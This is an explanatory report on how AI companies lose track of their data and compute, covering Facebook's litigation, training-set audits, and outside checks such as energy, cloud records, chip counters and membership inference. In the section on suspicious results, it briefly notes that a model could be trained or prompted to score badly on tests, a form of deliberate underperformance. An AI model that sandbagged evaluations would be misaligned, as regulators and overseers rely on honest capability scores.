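An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot creates a copy outside the company. The employer's network logs might show a visit to the chatbot's website, but usually not the pasted text. If the chatbot's operator trains on users' conversations, the contract could also end up in a training set and be inventoried only as "user chats".

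Samsung discovered in 2023 that employees had put internal source code into ChatGPT and banned such tools on company devices, Bloomberg reported that May. Samsung was concerned partly because data on another firm's servers is hard to retrieve and delete. A ban does not stop employees from using personal phones, and it may make them less willing to admit what they have shared.

Unapproved use also makes official records wrong. A compliance officer who doesn't know that staff are using a chatbot will leave its operator out of the company's GDPR records. Many published figures on how common unapproved use is come from firms that sell software to detect it, so they are weak evidence.

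### Facebook's missing map

The best-documented case of a large company losing track of its data is Facebook, now Meta. In 2021, privacy engineers in its advertising division wrote an internal document about the new privacy laws the company faced. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. They warned that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose.

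Motherboard published the document in 2022, retyping it to protect a source. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the document did not describe the company's extensive processes and controls, so it was inaccurate to treat it as proof of non-compliance. In a separate call, company representatives acknowledged that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, but said it had some controls, such as a flag that stayed with data when a user had opted out of its use for advertising.

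#### The request for the plaintiffs' data

A lawsuit against Facebook soon provided evidence under oath. Users had sued over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of people through a Facebook app. In November 2019 the users asked for everything Facebook held about the named plaintiffs, who represented the rest. Facebook handed over more than a million pages, mostly from "Download Your Information", a tool that any user can run.

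The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022) recounts that in October 2020 a judge ruled that the plaintiffs were also entitled to data Facebook had obtained from other companies or inferred from their behaviour. Facebook produced nothing more in response. In November 2021 Daniel Garrie, a special master (a neutral expert the court had appointed to resolve the dispute), ordered Facebook to list and describe the systems that might hold the plaintiffs' data. Facebook supplied a list of names without descriptions.

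Garrie then asked for the purpose of each system and the business units that used it. In a filing of 6 January 2022, Facebook (2022) answered that it had not compiled this information during its earlier efforts to inventory its data systems, and argued that doing so now would take more work than the case justified. Facebook therefore had some kind of inventory, but it lacked these details. The filing briefly described some systems, including one that prepared training data for the models that rank advertisements.

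#### The engineers' testimony

By the time two Facebook engineers testified on 17 February 2022, the company had narrowed a list of 149 data repositories to 55 systems that might contain users' data. (Press reports date the hearing to March, but the transcript is dated February.) Garrie asked which of the 55 held such data. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said he didn't believe "there's a single person that exists" who could answer, and that even a team would need significant effort. Steven Elia, a software engineering manager, did not recognise most of the names on the list. He said that each system had a team of engineers who understood it, but that they might not know every way other teams used it.

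They also explained in their testimony how this had happened. Facebook had started with two or three general storage systems. When one proved too slow or too expensive for a new product, engineers built a system specialised for one job. Nobody designed these systems to find everything about a particular person, because the products did not need that.

Zarashaw compared the problem to a newspaper archive indexed by language and date. To find every mention of a person's name, someone would have to read the whole archive or write new software to search it. Facebook's photo store worked similarly. To find a user's old photos, an engineer would have to get a list of photo identifiers from another system and then look up each one. Finding a post's author was much easier than finding all of an author's posts.

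Engineers often dropped the user's identifier as data moved between systems, partly because Facebook's policy was not to log personal information unless it was needed. Several systems also held copies of data stored elsewhere, including a search index and a cache, which keeps temporary copies so that programs can read them faster. Anyone counting what Facebook held would have had to work out which items were duplicates.

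Facebook had little written documentation. The Intercept (2022), the news site that first reported the testimony, quotes Zarashaw as saying that "the code is its own design document often". An engineer can learn from code where a program saves a photo, but may have to read through many layers of it. The code is unlikely to record why the company wanted the photo.

Garrie also asked how anyone could know that the Download Your Information file was complete. Zarashaw replied that finding what was missing would take even more work than building the tool, which had taken many years. An authority that receives a long, detailed file from a company has the same problem, because it can tell little from the file's length about what was left out.

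#### What the testimony proves

In Motherboard's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data*, a Meta spokesperson said it should surprise nobody that a single engineer could not say where all the information was. This is a fair point about the hearing, because Zarashaw was there mainly as an expert on how outside apps connect to Facebook, and the company's lawyer offered to find someone who knew the advertising systems. It is a weaker answer to the January filing, in which the lawyers spoke for the whole company and could consult anyone they liked.

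There was evidence that Facebook withheld data as well as evidence that it did not know what it held. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook had withheld at least 52 snapshots of their data, which came from a tool it had never mentioned. Facebook replied that the files it had already produced contained most of this data. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Notice of Motion, Motion, and Memorandum in Support of Motion* (2022) asked the court to punish the company. In February 2023 the judge ordered Facebook and its law firm to pay about $925,000 for obstructing the plaintiffs' requests for evidence.

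The engineers may well have been telling the truth about what they knew while the company resisted disclosing what it could find. Outsiders had trouble telling whether the company didn't know or didn't want to say, and a company can benefit from that uncertainty. A former employee told Motherboard that the leaked document gave Facebook legal cover, because a company of its size could plausibly claim not to know what data it had.

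#### How the court managed without an inventory

Garrie never obtained a full account of the 55 systems, and in July 2022 he settled for a sample. A classification tool had flagged 11,051 tables in Hive, Facebook's data warehouse, as possibly containing user identifiers. The plaintiffs had proposed seeing the first five rows of every table. Garrie instead ordered Facebook to provide the column names of all the flagged tables and to search 500 of them, less than 5%, with each side choosing half.

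He also ordered Facebook to produce the plaintiffs' data from its main storage system and a few kinds of advertising data. For most of the other systems, he decided that the burden of searching outweighed the value of anything that might be found. This was a sensible way to get evidence about a few people, but a regulator could not have used it to learn what Facebook held about everyone else. The sample also depended on a tool that could have missed tables.

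The case ended without resolving that question. Facebook agreed to pay $725 million, and the plaintiffs asked the court to approve the settlement in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion to Certify a Settlement Class*.

### What Meta has built since

Meta has since described a set of tools, called Privacy Aware Infrastructure, that address several of these gaps. Meta (2024) explained that it needed to rely less on people auditing data flows at particular points and more on software that controls those flows in real time. Its main tool for this, Policy Zones, uses information flow control, in which software attaches a rule to data and checks the rule when a program tries to move or use that data. This keeps the purpose attached to the data as it moves, a feature the engineers had found missing in 2021.

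The rules only work if the company knows which data it is attaching them to. According to Meta (2025), an early step is to record the structure and meaning of data assets such as tables and logs. The next step is to trace data lineage, which Meta (2025) said its work had shown the need to focus on early.

Meta (2025) described applying Policy Zones to the exabyte-scale data warehouse that supplies its AI training (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (October 2025) extended this description to generative AI products.

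InfoQ (2026), a software trade publication, explains how Meta collects the lineage. Engineers have built a shared library, PrivacyLib, into the layers of Meta's infrastructure. When a program reads or writes data, the library records this in a central graph, a map whose points are data assets and whose lines show data moving between them. Teams do not have to write their own tracking code, so the map depends less on each team remembering to document its work. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, a conference talk by Meta employees Jha and Aydin, reports that the graph has billions of these lines.

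All these accounts come from Meta's own staff, so they are not an independent test of how much data the graph misses. But they make it hard to argue that tracking data lineage is impossible at Facebook's scale. They also suggest it is expensive, since one of the world's richest technology companies was still extending its system years after the engineers' warning.

### Training sets and documentation debt

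Unlike a company's internal data, which began with its own products, much of the data used to train AI models comes from other people's websites and reaches the company through other organisations. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "documentation debt" for what happens when developers collect data faster than they describe it, until the dataset is too large to document afterwards. Adding another million web pages without notes saves time at first, but anyone who later wants to describe the dataset has to examine all of them.

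A backlog of undocumented data can quickly become too large to check by hand. DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset for training image models, has 12.8 billion images with captions. One person spending ten seconds on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 18,000 years to check them all.

#### Missing licences

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets, of a kind used mainly to fine-tune language models. The group compared the licences it found with those shown on the popular websites that host the datasets. The websites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they showed were wrong. A developer that copied a licence from the hosting page into its inventory would often have recorded the wrong one.

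The group released a tool for looking up its corrected records, and in 2024 it published a second audit, of about 14,000 web domains. The group found that within a single year, website owners had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. An inventory therefore needs the date a crawler copied each page, because the owner's permission may have changed since.

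#### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public list of about 5 billion links to images, with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in it that were suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. He used the dataset's own safety scores to select suspicious links, and software compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. Fingerprint matching mainly detects images that someone has already identified, so the true number was probably higher.

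LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it that month and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. By then developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train well-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. The corrected list did not change the copies that companies had already downloaded or the models they had trained. A company could find out whether it was affected only if it knew which links it had used and which models it had trained on the images.

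#### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025) looked for personal information in CommonPool, an image dataset that its creators intended as a successor to LAION-5B. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's CVs. The creators had run face-detection software so that faces would be blurred by default in users' copies, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

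CommonPool's creators had warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data, but they did not specify which images were sensitive or how many there were. They also said the dataset was for academic research, yet released it under a licence that allows commercial use. Users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets about 2.2 million times. Because AI companies often do not disclose their training data, Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model had used CommonPool.

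CommonPool also shows why a dataset's name is a poor record of its contents. Its creators distribute a table of web addresses, and each user runs a program that downloads the images. Website owners often delete and replace images, so two companies that run the program a year apart will get different collections under the same name. The table includes a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file, so a company can check whether it received the same image as the creators. But the company has to keep the results of that check to know later what it trained on.

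Responsibility for the contents is just as scattered. An image in CommonPool passed from a website to Common Crawl's archive, then to the dataset's creators, to the company that hosts the table and finally to a developer. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Each organisation in such a chain can believe that another holds the records.

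### How a company builds a data inventory

A usable inventory needs to be detailed enough to answer a question that nobody had thought of when the company collected the data. For the support messages in the earlier example, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 40 million messages in English and German, with free text | Staff overlook the health data |
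| Locations | Support system, warehouse, two derived tables, backups | The company deletes one copy and keeps the others |
| Source and dates | Customers, since March 2022 | Nobody can tell which terms applied |
| Purpose and permission | Answering customers; no permission for other uses | Another team trains a model on the messages |
| Size before and after filtering | 9 billion tokens, then 6 billion | The company cannot state how much it trained on |
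| Products and models | Reply-drafting model, versions 2 and 3 | A complaint cannot be linked to a model |
| Responsible team | Support engineering | Questions go unanswered after someone leaves |

For data from outside, Shen and colleagues would add the contracts with suppliers and, for personal data, whether and how anyone obtained consent.

A large company cannot fill in such a table by hand for thousands of datasets, so it uses scanning software for the first pass. The scanner connects to each storage system, lists the tables and files, and examines a sample of each. It identifies some data by its pattern, such as the 16 digits of many credit card numbers, and uses a trained model to identify less regular kinds, such as medical notes. Staff then confirm the results and add what the scanner cannot detect, including each dataset's purpose.

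Scanners miss some of what they are looking for and flag other things by mistake, and both kinds of error add up in large collections. In a test by CommonPool's creators, the face detector they chose found about 91% of faces, and about 76% of the things it marked as faces really were faces. For a commercial alternative from Amazon, the figures were about 94% and 86%. In a collection with a billion faces, a detector that finds 91% misses 90 million.

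Scans for rare data produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of a company's 10 million documents contain health information, and a scanner finds 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9,000 documents correctly and 99,900 by mistake, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Staff who have to check 108,900 documents may make the scanner less sensitive, and it will then miss more than the original 1,000 health documents. The scanner also misses everything in systems that nobody has connected it to, such as an old server from an acquisition.

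Tools can trace data's lineage, meaning where it came from, in several ways. Some read the code that creates a table and note which tables it draws on, but this can include a route that no data ever took. Others, such as Meta's library, record reads and writes as programs run, but only after someone installs the tool. Tools can also compare the contents of two datasets and infer that one came from the other, but this fails when a program has rewritten the data, for example by summarising it.

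Lineage records are also often too coarse to answer a legal question. A lineage graph may show that a training set came from the table of support messages without showing which messages remained after filtering. The record stops when an employee saves a file to a laptop or sends it to a contractor, unless someone logs the transfer.

An official audit suggests that people struggle even with short inventories. US federal agencies have to list the ways they use AI, and in December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on those lists. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, an average of 60 each. Only five had given complete information about every use, and two had included uses that they later decided were not AI. These lists covered projects rather than datasets, but listing 60 projects is far easier than mapping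 11,051 tables.

A company with years of undocumented data can save effort by starting from its models. For each model it still offers, engineers can look for the final training files, trace them back through the filtering code to the sources, and ask the people who did the work before they leave the company. Some gaps will remain, and the EU accepts them in the training summaries of older models if the provider explains why the information is missing. For newer models, the company needs to record each source when it collects the data, while the engineer who chose it can still say where it came from.

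## Can an outsider check figures the company cannot vouch for?

An outsider can often work out a rough limit on the compute a company used without seeing its logs, because someone had to buy or rent the chips and pay for the electricity. Today's checks are too imprecise to settle cases close to a threshold. Training data is much harder to check. A finished model contains no list of its training data, and the best statistical tests for whether a particular text was included are only somewhat better than guessing.

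### Recalculating the company's own estimate

The easiest check uses figures the provider should already have. The AI Office can ask for two estimates of compute, one based on hardware and one on architecture, along with the number of chips, hours, parameters and tokens behind them, and repeat the calculations. Erben and colleagues consider this check highly feasible because the AI Act already requires the documentation and lets the Commission request it.

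Comparing the two estimates will not expose an omission that affects both. Suppose a company has lost track of a reinforcement learning stage that took 3 × 10^24 operations. It adds up the chip-hours for pre-training and gets 8.4 × 10^24, then applies the formula to the pre-training tokens and gets 8 × 10^24. The estimates agree closely, but the true total is about 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that invents its figures can also make the two estimates agree. Erben and colleagues accept that this method cannot detect fraud, because only someone with access to the hardware could confirm the inputs directly.

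### Energy use

An electricity meter's reading does not depend on the training team's notes. Suppose a data centre used 10 gigawatt-hours during a training run, and each H100 drew 1.25 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. That makes 8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but at 30% only about 8.5 × 10^24. The meter reading would show that the model was near the threshold, but not which side it was on.

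The authority has to see the actual meter reading or electricity bill. If the provider has estimated its energy consumption from its compute, as the AI Act allows, the energy and compute figures will match even if both are wrong.

An outsider also can't learn much from power use about what the chips were doing. Climate simulations and financial models can draw as much electricity as AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify such work as training. Smaller training runs can be hard to distinguish from a site's normal power use. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

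### Cloud companies' records

Cloud companies know which chips each customer rented and for how long, because they charge for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that customers can give a false name but can hardly alter these billing records. Cloud companies said in six interviews for the paper that they often also monitor network traffic and how heavily the chips are used, mainly to improve their services.

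A regulator can use a bill for rented chips to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 60 days had enough capacity for 5.1 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, or about 2 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. But the customer may have spent most of that time running experiments or answering users' questions. If training one model took up 40% of the work, it used only about 8 × 10^24 operations. Bills are more conclusive for small customers. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for the same period could not have reached 10^25 operations even at peak speed, unless it had other chips.

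A cloud company could find out how much of the work was training by using software that classifies jobs by their patterns of power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier, built with data on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, that distinguished AI jobs across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in practice, because researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that it should report, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs. It will find 19 of the training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs.

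Each cloud company sees only the work done on its own chips, so when a developer divides its training among several suppliers, each has a record of only part of the total. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so their hardware records, even if accurate, are not independent evidence.

The location of data centres is a further problem for the EU. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate by Pilz and colleagues that around 75% of them are outside Europe. The Commission would therefore have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which a provider asks its cloud company for usage data and passes it to the regulator. This would suit a company that has genuinely lost its own records, but a company with something to hide could choose not to ask for the data.

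### Finding customers and clusters

A regulator cannot check the compute used for a model it does not know exists. Know-your-customer checks could help by identifying everyone who rents enough chips for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. The companies would not need to see the customer's code or data.

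These checks depend on knowing who the customer is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that chip exporters collect the names of a high-risk customer's owners and directors, the addresses of its facilities and its intended use of the chips. It rates this as only moderately effective, because a buyer can hide behind shell companies and the corporate databases used for screening may be incomplete. The EU would need a new law to impose such checks for AI training, although it already requires similar checks to combat money laundering. The US chip rule also requires ownership checks, but only to control exports.

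Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. These audits could test the figures that operators calculate for themselves under the chip rule, but none exist yet for export controls.

Regulators could also map large computing clusters. Companies sometimes announce their purchases, as Meta did when it said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Chip makers could report large sales, and satellite or infrared images can reveal undeclared sites. But a map would show only who could train a large model. At 40% utilisation, 350,000 H100s working together would perform 10^25 operations in less than a day, so regulators would learn almost nothing about any particular model from knowing that Meta has them. The map would be more useful for finding a company that nobody had thought of as a large developer.

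Visiting a data centre is more reliable if the inspectors know what should be there. US export record-keeping rules do not generally require an inventory of the chips at each site, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men set out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines that had already left, and that one posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

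### Suspicious results and inside information

A regulator can also check a reported compute total against what the model can do. Ability tends to rise with compute, so an unusually good model with a low reported total may deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models reported to be well below the threshold. The method needs no company records, so it still works when nobody at the company knows the true total.

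Test scores cannot prove that a compute figure is wrong, because better data or training methods can improve a model without much compute. Unexpectedly high scores are therefore a reason to request the logs, but weak grounds for a fine. A developer could also train or prompt a model to score badly on tests.

Employees may know about work that the official total leaves out. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and staff at both developers and cloud companies could come forward. When records are scattered, it may be that no single employee knows the total. But an engineer who ran one training stage could still show that the company had omitted it, which might be enough to prove that a reported total just below the threshold was too low.

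### Monitoring built into chips

The most direct check would be for chips to count their own operations. H100s already have counters that record operations and memory use, but these are meant for finding faults. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as too easy to tamper with to serve as evidence against an uncooperative owner. It cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A regulator would therefore have to wait at least five and a half years for widespread secure counters, and older chips without them would still exist.

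A count of operations alone would not show which ones belonged to a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that training and other AI work consist of the same basic arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart on a single chip. It proposes compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre explains enough of the chips' work that the unexplained part is too small for a hidden training run. Suppose a data centre can perform 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors can confirm what 95% of them were for, the remaining 5 × 10^24 are too few to reach the EU's threshold, but if they can confirm only 85%, the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 are enough to exceed it.

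An inspector could confirm some of the declared work by running parts of it again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding physical sensors outside the chips, so that inspectors need not rely on the chips' own reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would issue a receipt for each job, so that a developer could prove, without revealing its code, that it had not exceeded a threshold. All these methods require a nearly complete account of what the chips did. A company that had not recorded which jobs it ran would fail these checks even if it had done nothing wrong.

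Checking where a chip is is easier than checking what it has done. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The bill would also accept periodic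 inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a company could move the evidence before an inspection if the timing were predictable. In November 2026, Congress was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation.

| Check on compute | What it needs | What it can miss | Can the EU use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
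| Comparing two estimates | The provider's inputs | Omissions from both; invented figures | Yes |
| Energy use | Meter readings for the run | What the chips were doing | Yes, as a rough check |
| Cloud records | Bills, power and network data | Work on other suppliers' chips or the developer's own | Voluntarily; compulsory access needs new law and help from abroad |
| Know-your-customer checks | Customers' identities and chip-hours | Hidden owners; what the customer trained | Needs new law |
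| Map of clusters | Announcements, sales records, images | Which models the owner trained | Yes, from public sources; compulsory reports need new law |
| Unexpectedly good performance | Test results | Better data or methods; deliberate underperformance | Yes, to choose models for investigation |
| Whistleblowers | An employee who knows | Anything that no employee recorded or noticed | Yes |
| Secure counters in chips | New hardware in most data centres | Work on older chips | No, the technology is not ready |

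### Levels of access to data

No meter or bill shows what is in a dataset, so an outsider's ability to check it depends on how much of it the company reveals. Shen and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | What kinds of data the company says it used | Whether the description is true or complete |
| Membership queries | Whether the company says a particular document was in the dataset | Whether the answer is correct |
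| Samples | What some of the data looks like | Rare documents, and anything left out of the sample |
| Full access | What is in the files provided | Whether the model trained on those files and no others |

A company's description of its data can be so vague that no evidence could contradict it. In its summary under California's AB 2013, Google says its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which would be true of almost any dataset. People who supplied or labelled the data are the most likely to notice a false description. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to rely on these people's complaints to check claims about pay or consent, because nobody can test such claims by questioning the model.

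A large, random sample can answer a general question about a dataset, such as whether it represents different groups of people fairly, but is almost useless for finding one book. If a dataset has 10 billion documents and the book appears once, a random sample of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

An auditor can test whether a model trained on the files a company hands over, for example by checking whether the model predicts them better than similar texts. Even an auditor with full access will find it much harder to show that the company handed over everything, because the auditor doesn't know what else to test for. A company that has lost track of a dataset may honestly call an incomplete set of files complete.

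Training logs could let an outsider check some of these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method called proof-of-learning. The developer regularly saves the model's parameters during training and notes which data it used next. An auditor can then repeat parts of the training and see whether the results match. The method needs more research before anyone could rely on it for a large model, and a developer cannot create the logs after training has finished.

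### Why the model does not reveal its training data

Training changes a model's parameters slightly with each batch of text, and the later changes blend with the earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 38 tokens for every parameter it has, far too many to store word for word. It can still reproduce some passages, especially those that appeared many times in the training data.

Asking a model to recite a text is therefore a poor test of whether it was trained on that text. A model may fail to produce a passage it has memorised, and Shen and colleagues note that even determined attempts to extract training data recover only some of it. They also cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which language models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data, by piecing them together from other texts.

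### Membership inference

Membership inference, a more sensitive approach, measures how well the model predicts a text instead of checking whether the model repeats it. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and it usually gives higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains that this difference is hard to isolate in large models because texts inside and outside the training data are so alike. A standard legal notice, for example, is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on that copy. One simple method corrects for this by comparing the model's score with how much ordinary file-compression software can shrink the text.

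In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods of detecting whether a model trained on a given text. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data, so the right answers were known. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it of similar quality, date and wording. The best methods, including the one based on file compression, scored 0.68 on average. This means that, given one text the model trained on and one it did not, they would rank the two correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

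That is too weak to settle a dispute about one text. If the scores for used and unused texts follow bell curves of equal width, a method at this level that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts will detect only about 16% of the used ones. A novelist whose book was not flagged could not conclude that the developer had left it out.

The average also hides large differences between types of data. The compression method scored 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, which included curated mathematics problems, but only 0.59 on pre-training data, which included web pages and academic papers. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several methods on the smaller Pythia models and found that none did significantly better than chance overall.

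Detection methods looked more successful in some earlier tests because those tests were easier. One compared Wikipedia text from before 2017, which the models had been trained on, with text from after 2023, which they could not have been trained on. A method could score well by telling old writing from new, without detecting whether a model had been trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched their two groups of texts, some methods' scores changed by as much as 0.42.

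*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger datasets and fewer repetitions weaken the trace each text leaves, so researchers now often test whole collections. A newspaper could combine the weak signals from thousands of its articles, but it would need to compare them with similar articles that the developer certainly had not used. Its newest articles would be unsuitable because they differ in date and subject. The methods that Shi and colleagues tested also need the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models do not always provide.

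Data owners can hide unique phrases or statistical patterns in their work before they publish it. If a model later responds to these marks as if it had been trained on them, that is much stronger evidence that the work was in its training data. Shen and colleagues warn that the marks have to survive the developer's filtering and any later changes to the model. Marking also doesn't help with works that developers have already copied.

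### Searching the data itself

A court can order a company to let outsiders inspect its data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case that a group of authors brought in 2023, a US district court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorised use of their work. The inspectors still had to decide what to search for and what would count as a match.

Inspectors can check whether a dataset contains a book by searching for exact phrases from it, but Shen and colleagues point out that this can miss copies with typing errors, paraphrases and translations. A looser search finds more of them but also returns texts that merely quote the book or use the same common expressions. Someone has to read and judge each result, and the inspectors may have to repeat the search for every version of the dataset the developer used.

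Shi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to find texts that OLMo 2 had not seen, even though they had its full training data and software to index it. They measured the share of each candidate's 13-token sequences that also appeared in the training data, and rejected any text with a share of 20% or more. No candidate passed from two of the sources, scientific papers from arXiv and a collection of mathematical proofs and code. A search for shared phrases would have made many of these texts look like training data, although they came from outside the training set.

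A developer with good data lineage could answer many of these questions from its source records and reserve the full search for disputed cases. Without lineage, the inspectors have to examine the text itself, and they cannot tell from a match alone whether the text came from a licensed copy, a pirated one or a quotation on someone's website.

### The example of food labels

Supporters of data transparency often compare it to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt because nutrition labels can be inaccurate and regulators do little to police them. Drawing on a 2015 article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, they report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random checks. Between 1998 and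 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

Companies therefore mostly check their own labels. Competitors can sue over false ones, as the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola, but US federal law gives shoppers no similar right. Shen and colleagues expect data summaries to have the same weakness, because few regulators have the staff to check them.

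Summaries of AI training data are harder to check than food labels because the data is not in the product. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C without the manufacturer's help, but an outsider who buys access to a model cannot measure its training data this way. The FDA's 48% figure shows how inaccurate labels can be even when anyone with a laboratory can test them.

### What suppliers can tell an investigator

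A company that uses compute on a large scale almost always relies on other firms. A chip maker has a record of the sale, a cloud company has the rental bill, and an electricity supplier has the meter readings. None of these firms knows exactly how many operations went into a particular model, but together their records can show whether the company's figure is plausible. A company that has lost its own logs can also use these records to make a new estimate.

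Some data leaves similar evidence. A publisher that licensed its archive has a contract, and a website's logs may show that a developer's crawler visited. But if the developer used Common Crawl's archive, the logs show only Common Crawl's crawler, and the website's owner can't tell who downloaded the pages later. The archive's host might have a record of the download, but not of which pages the developer kept or which model it trained on them. The developer makes those choices internally, and if nobody there recorded them, an investigator can't get the information from a supplier.

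## What does the law do when a company says it does not know?

A company is rarely exempt from an AI rule because it lacks information, but not knowing can delay a duty or make a breach hard to prove. Some rules allow the company to give an estimate, some require it to prove that it complies, and others treat the missing record as an offence in itself.

### When the two weeks begin

Under the AI Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the compute requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks start when the provider forecasts that a model will cross the threshold or, if nobody makes a forecast, when the model crosses it, even if no one at the company notices.

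If a company has lost track of the training stage that took its model over the threshold, its notification may already be months late. The extra duties for models with systemic risk also began when the model crossed the threshold, and the European Commission's guidelines (2025) confirm that this applies to providers that failed to notify. The company could therefore discover that it should have been assessing the model's risks for the past year.

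According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine the company only if the company acted "intentionally or negligently". Article 101 does not define negligence. A company that never logged a large training stage would struggle to argue that it had been careful, while one that lost its logs in a fire would have a better case.

Article 52 also does not specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see that a run will pass 10^25 operations weeks before the lawyers who file the notification hear about it.

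### Six points at which a provider might know

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a model into six points, at each of which the provider knows more about the final total:

| Point | Usual timing | What the provider knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Rough size of the model and dataset | Still quite uncertain |
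| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Settings tested on small models | Methods may change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | Measured speed of the chips | Company has already committed the money |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | Final total | Too late to prevent anything |

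They recommend the fourth point, when the provider commits its chips, because the provider can then estimate its compute use confidently but has not yet used most of the compute. They also recommend that the provider send more details after training and again when the model is final. Because the provider has two weeks to notify, one that commits its chips five days before training could send the first notice nine days into the run.

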